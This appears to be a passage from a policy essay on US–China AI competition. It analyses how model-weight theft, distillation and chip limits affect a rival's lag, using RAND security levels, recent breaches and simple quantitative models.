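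Whether they are right depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is. Suppose a government values winning at *W*, a shared agreement at *R* and losing control of the system at −*D*, and thinks it would lose control with probability *p*. It prefers to keep an agreement that its rival is also keeping only if

*R* > (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*.

Verification may be enough to sustain an agreement when *p* is high, but when *p* is near zero and *W* is large, a government would want to cheat even if it knew its rival was honest. Katzke and Futerman's case is therefore strongest for governments that already take loss of control seriously.

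In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI's summary, he proposed first placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. An agreed pace might help leading companies such as Anthropic keep their position, but the measured leads support Amodei's view that companies would have to coordinate. If a Chinese rival is about six months behind, American companies could pause together for a few months and still be ahead. A company that paused alone would probably be overtaken sooner, because most of its closest competitors are American.

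## What stolen model weights would give a rival

A company six months behind the leader could in principle catch up in a day by stealing the leader's model. Soviet factories took nearly four years to make the bomb that Fuchs's documents described, but a thief who took a model's weights could run the model as soon as he had enough chips.

### What the weights contain and what they leave out

In Ord's diagram of the steps to a plutonium bomb, developing the implosion bomb is a single box. A country that stole the design still had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate the plutonium. An AI model's weights, by contrast, are the result of every step in building the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls them the "end-product of that entire investment".

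Model weights are also easy to copy. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training a model of that size takes around 10²⁵ operations, according to the rough figures in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025).

Running the model takes chips, because their memory has to hold the weights. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the trillion-weight model needs at least

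1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, or 13 chips,

and a few more for the work itself. A single copy can serve many users at once, but a company with millions of customers needs thousands of chips.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the developer of a closed model can watch how people use it and block some uses, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. A rival could also train a stolen model further for its own purposes.

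The weights do not include the training data, the training software or the records of failed experiments, and nobody can reliably work these out from the weights. A thief would therefore have a finished model without the instructions for making it, whereas Pakistan had instructions for a bomb but at first could not build one. This matters less to a company half a year behind, which already has its own data, software and researchers and could probably learn something from studying the better model. A government starting from nothing could use the stolen model but would have little idea how to build its successor.

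### How well companies protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organization RAND, defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop at each level.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
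| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable agencies in their top-priority operations |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to level 3. Others have made no public commitment. A rival government would attack at level 4 or 5, and the review cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The commitments therefore don't cover the attackers who could most affect a national lead. In *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*, Hayes quotes a similar judgment from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's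 nonprofit: "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments."

There were no known confirmed, public cases of model weight theft as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. None seems to have become public since, although outsiders have broken into AI companies. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how a company called Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's business systems in 2026. Cathedral's staff had tried for several days without success, but the agents succeeded in less than 12 hours. Anthropic said Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems but no source code or weights.

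Another case involved an alleged insider. In October 2026, the authorities arrested a man accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room in San Francisco, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*). The charge is unproven.

The lack of a publicly known theft is weak evidence that the weights are safe. In the summer of 1945, no theft of the American bomb design had been confirmed either, and Fuchs did not confess until 1950. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A company that did notice would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the government that stole the model would also want to keep the theft secret.

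### Distillation

A company that can't steal a model can still distill it by asking it many questions and training its own model on the replies. Developers also use distillation legitimately, for instance to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model.

American companies have complained since early 2025 that Chinese companies distill their models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft banned accounts they suspected of it soon after DeepSeek's app became popular, and that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in 2026. According to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that his American company, xAI, had also trained models on OpenAI's output.

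On 8 September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American AI models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) claims that the companies had taken billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from these models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the "critical core" of their work and says that it made development much faster and cheaper. Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, warned that distillation threatened "to close the gap", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*.

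The advisory establishes less than its language suggests. The agencies don't estimate how many months any company saved, and at least one detail is puzzling. They say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5's release also falls outside the dates they give.

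The volume of text is small beside what a model trains on. Ord puts the training data of a GPT-4-level model at about 10 trillion tokens. If a company collected 10 billion tokens from American models, that would be

10¹⁰ ÷ 10¹³ = 0.1%

of the total. This doesn't make it unimportant. The last stages of training use far less text than the first, and a few million well-chosen examples of good reasoning or programming can teach a model habits that it would not pick up from ordinary web pages. Still, the company has to have a capable model of its own before the examples are much use, and for that it needs chips, data and skilled staff.

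Distillation is therefore a poor substitute for the weights. It passes on only the abilities that show up in the answers, and it works only on models the rival can access, usually released ones. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but American and British government testers found K3 far behind the leading American models.

The leader can also interfere with distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies improve detection, share information, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. The United States similarly made sure that the uranium it sent the Soviet Union was impure. One drawback of altering answers is that customers whom a company wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation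 attacks* (Martindale, 2026) adds that direct requests may be simple enough to stop, but that rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

If distillation has helped Chinese companies as much as the agencies believe, blocking it would lengthen their measured lag of about half a year. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is consistent with this, but only one unnamed source linked the delay to better American safeguards.

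### How long a stolen model keeps a rival level

A simple model shows how long a theft would help. Suppose the leader improves its best model steadily, and a rival *L* months behind improves its own at the same pace. One day the rival steals the leader's best model. If it can run the stolen model but not improve it, the gap is zero on that day and then grows by a month every month. Meanwhile the rival's own researchers carry on, and after *L* months they have a model as good as the stolen one. The theft no longer helps. After *t* months, then,

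gap = the smaller of *t* and *L*.

If a rival steals a new model every *T* months, the gap never exceeds the smaller of *T* and *L*. If *T* is no longer than *L*, the average gap is *T*/2. If *T* is longer, the gap stays at *L* for part of each cycle and the average is *L* − *L*²/(2*T*). The table uses a lead of six months.

| Time between thefts | Largest gap (months) | Average gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
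| 1 month | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 months | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 6 | 3 |
| 12 months | 6 | 4.5 |
| 24 months | 6 | 5.25 |
| No thefts | 6 | 6 |

One theft a year cuts the average gap by only a quarter, while one a month almost removes it. So a spy who stays in place, as Fuchs did, would be much more useful to a rival than a single break-in. It also means that a company that discovers a theft and fixes the vulnerability prevents most of the damage, as long as the thief cannot build on the stolen weights.

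A rival that steals a model can at most catch up with the leader, so the leads measured so far are too short for a theft to erase the "potentially years of technological advantage" that *AI Security Priorities* warns about. But the real lead may be longer than public comparisons suggest. If the leader waits three months to release its best model and the rival releases its own immediately, a measured lead of six months is really nine. A rival with a thief inside the company could take the unreleased model and gain all nine months.

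The gain also lasts longer if the rival can improve the stolen model. Suppose it manages this at a fraction *s* of the leader's pace. The gap then grows by only 1 − *s* months each month, and the theft keeps helping for

*L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months.

With a six-month lead and *s* at one half, that is a year. A rival that could improve the model as fast as the leader did would stay level indefinitely. A close follower is the most likely to manage this, but it also gains the least from the theft because it was already near the leader.

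### Ideas, weights and chips

Spies can also steal methods that the weights don't reveal. How much these would help a rival depends on why the leader is ahead. If models improve mainly because companies train them with more computing power, a report on the leader's algorithms wouldn't help a rival much without the chips. If the leader is ahead because of an insight like implosion, a few pages might be enough. A lead can also depend on a great deal of engineering detail, such as how to select data and keep a large training run from failing. That can fill thousands of pages, but spies can steal that much; the Soviets received about 10,000 pages from theirs. The hardest thing to steal would be a good researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying, because people mostly acquire it by working with other good researchers.

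With stolen weights, by contrast, a rival gains more when the lead depends more on computing power, because the leader has already used that power to train them. Theft could therefore get around controls on the chips a rival needs for training. A Chinese company can rent about 760 H100s under the American threshold, which is too few to train a new flagship model, but at 16 chips a copy they could run 47 copies of the trillion-weight model.

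Ord gives a reason to expect stolen weights to become less valuable. Since o1, companies have been able to get better answers by spending more on inference. He considers a case in which training compute stops growing at about GPT-4's level while inference compute grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which has been falling by about three-quarters each year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which for a widely used model would cost far more than training.

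His formula makes it possible to work out how much the thief saves. Let *N* be the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, *d* the number of answers the model gives and *I* the number of tokens it produces for each. Leaving out the later stages of training and some constant factors, the total computing cost is

*ND* + *dNI*.

Stealing the weights saves *ND*, so the share saved is *D* ÷ (*D* + *dI*). The table uses Ord's 10 trillion tokens for *D* and compares a commercial service with a user who has far fewer tasks.

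| Tokens per answer | Share saved, 10 billion answers | Share saved, 100 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 50% |

Heavy inference therefore makes stealing a model nearly pointless for anyone who wants to run a large business on it. Banerjee similarly argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on sale. But an intelligence agency with a few important tasks is closer to the right-hand column, where theft saves at least half the cost even when the model reasons at length.

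A shortage of chips can also make the stolen model less capable. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as 10⁰·⁷, or five times, as much pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Computing power for pre-training grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. A rival that gives the model as much work as the leader does, with a fraction *c* of the leader's chips, therefore falls behind by roughly

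12 × log₁₀(1/*c*) months.

That comes to nearly four months with half the chips and a year with a tenth of them. Stealing the weights does not remove this part of the gap. A rival with a tenth of the chips and a six-month lead to make up would go from 18 months behind to 12 on the day of the theft, then fall back to 18 within half a year. These estimates probably overstate the delay, because algorithms improve as well as hardware, so a year of real progress is worth more than a fivefold increase in computing power. The rival could also avoid much of the delay by using the model for fewer tasks.

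Ord's case depends on training having stalled, and he wrote when reports suggested that larger training runs had brought only modest gains. He also considers the opposite possibility, that companies use the extra inference during training. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations improved on those suggestions. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's results, and used the better network to guide the next search. Over 40 days and millions of games, the network learned to predict much of what had originally taken a search to find.

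On the Go rating scale, the finished program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. A thief who stole the network but lacked the computing power for the search would have had a player of roughly professional standard. With the search, no human could have beaten it. The weights alone were still valuable because DeepMind had used inference to play millions of games to produce them. If AI companies now train language models in a similar way, heavy use of inference in training makes their weights more valuable to a thief.

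### When a stolen model can do research

Everything so far assumes that the stolen model does not help the rival's researchers. If it does, the gain may not run out. Suppose that after the theft the rival's own research proceeds at *v* times the leader's pace. Its researchers match the stolen model after *L*/*v* months, and from then on the gap is *L* − (*v* − 1)*t*. With a six-month lead:

| Rival's pace compared with the leader's | Months until its own model matches the stolen one | Gap a year after the theft (months) |
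|---|---|---|
| Half | 12 | 12 |
| Three quarters | 8 | 9 |
| Equal | 6 | 6 |
| One and a half times | 4 | 0 |

The last row is unlikely, since the leader has the same model, will soon have a better one and probably has more chips. The upper rows matter more. A leader that uses its own AI for research might pull away from a rival whose models are worse at research. If the rival would otherwise have worked at half the leader's pace, and the theft let it work at the same pace, the gap a year later would be half what it would have been without the theft. By then the stolen model would be long out of date.

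*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario with larger numbers, in which one generation of a company's AI speeds up its research by a factor of two to three, and early estimates for the next generation put the factor at ten. A rival with only the older generation would work at about a quarter of the leader's pace. Over a year it would fall nine months behind, and each of those months would equal ten months of research at the original pace. Under those conditions, a theft could erase years of advantage. However, the numbers are assumptions for a planning exercise, and measured progress at the frontier has not yet visibly accelerated.

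Chips would limit this kind of gain as well, because AI researchers need computing power both to run and to carry out experiments. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed a hundred times as much inference, a million copies would become 10,000, and a rival with a tenth of the chips could run 1,000. Those 1,000 copies might still be very useful to a company with only a few hundred good researchers, but they would be competing with the original developer's 10,000.

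Stolen weights would therefore be worth most to a rival with plenty of chips, around the time models begin to do much of the research themselves. A developer that waited for clear signs of that moment before improving its security might be too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some improvements could come fairly quickly, but closing the gaps in security would take large investments in hardware, software, staff and buildings. Wasil and colleagues want the government to make sure that developers have suitable protection before they build such a model, because Washington might be able to do very little once a copy has been stolen.
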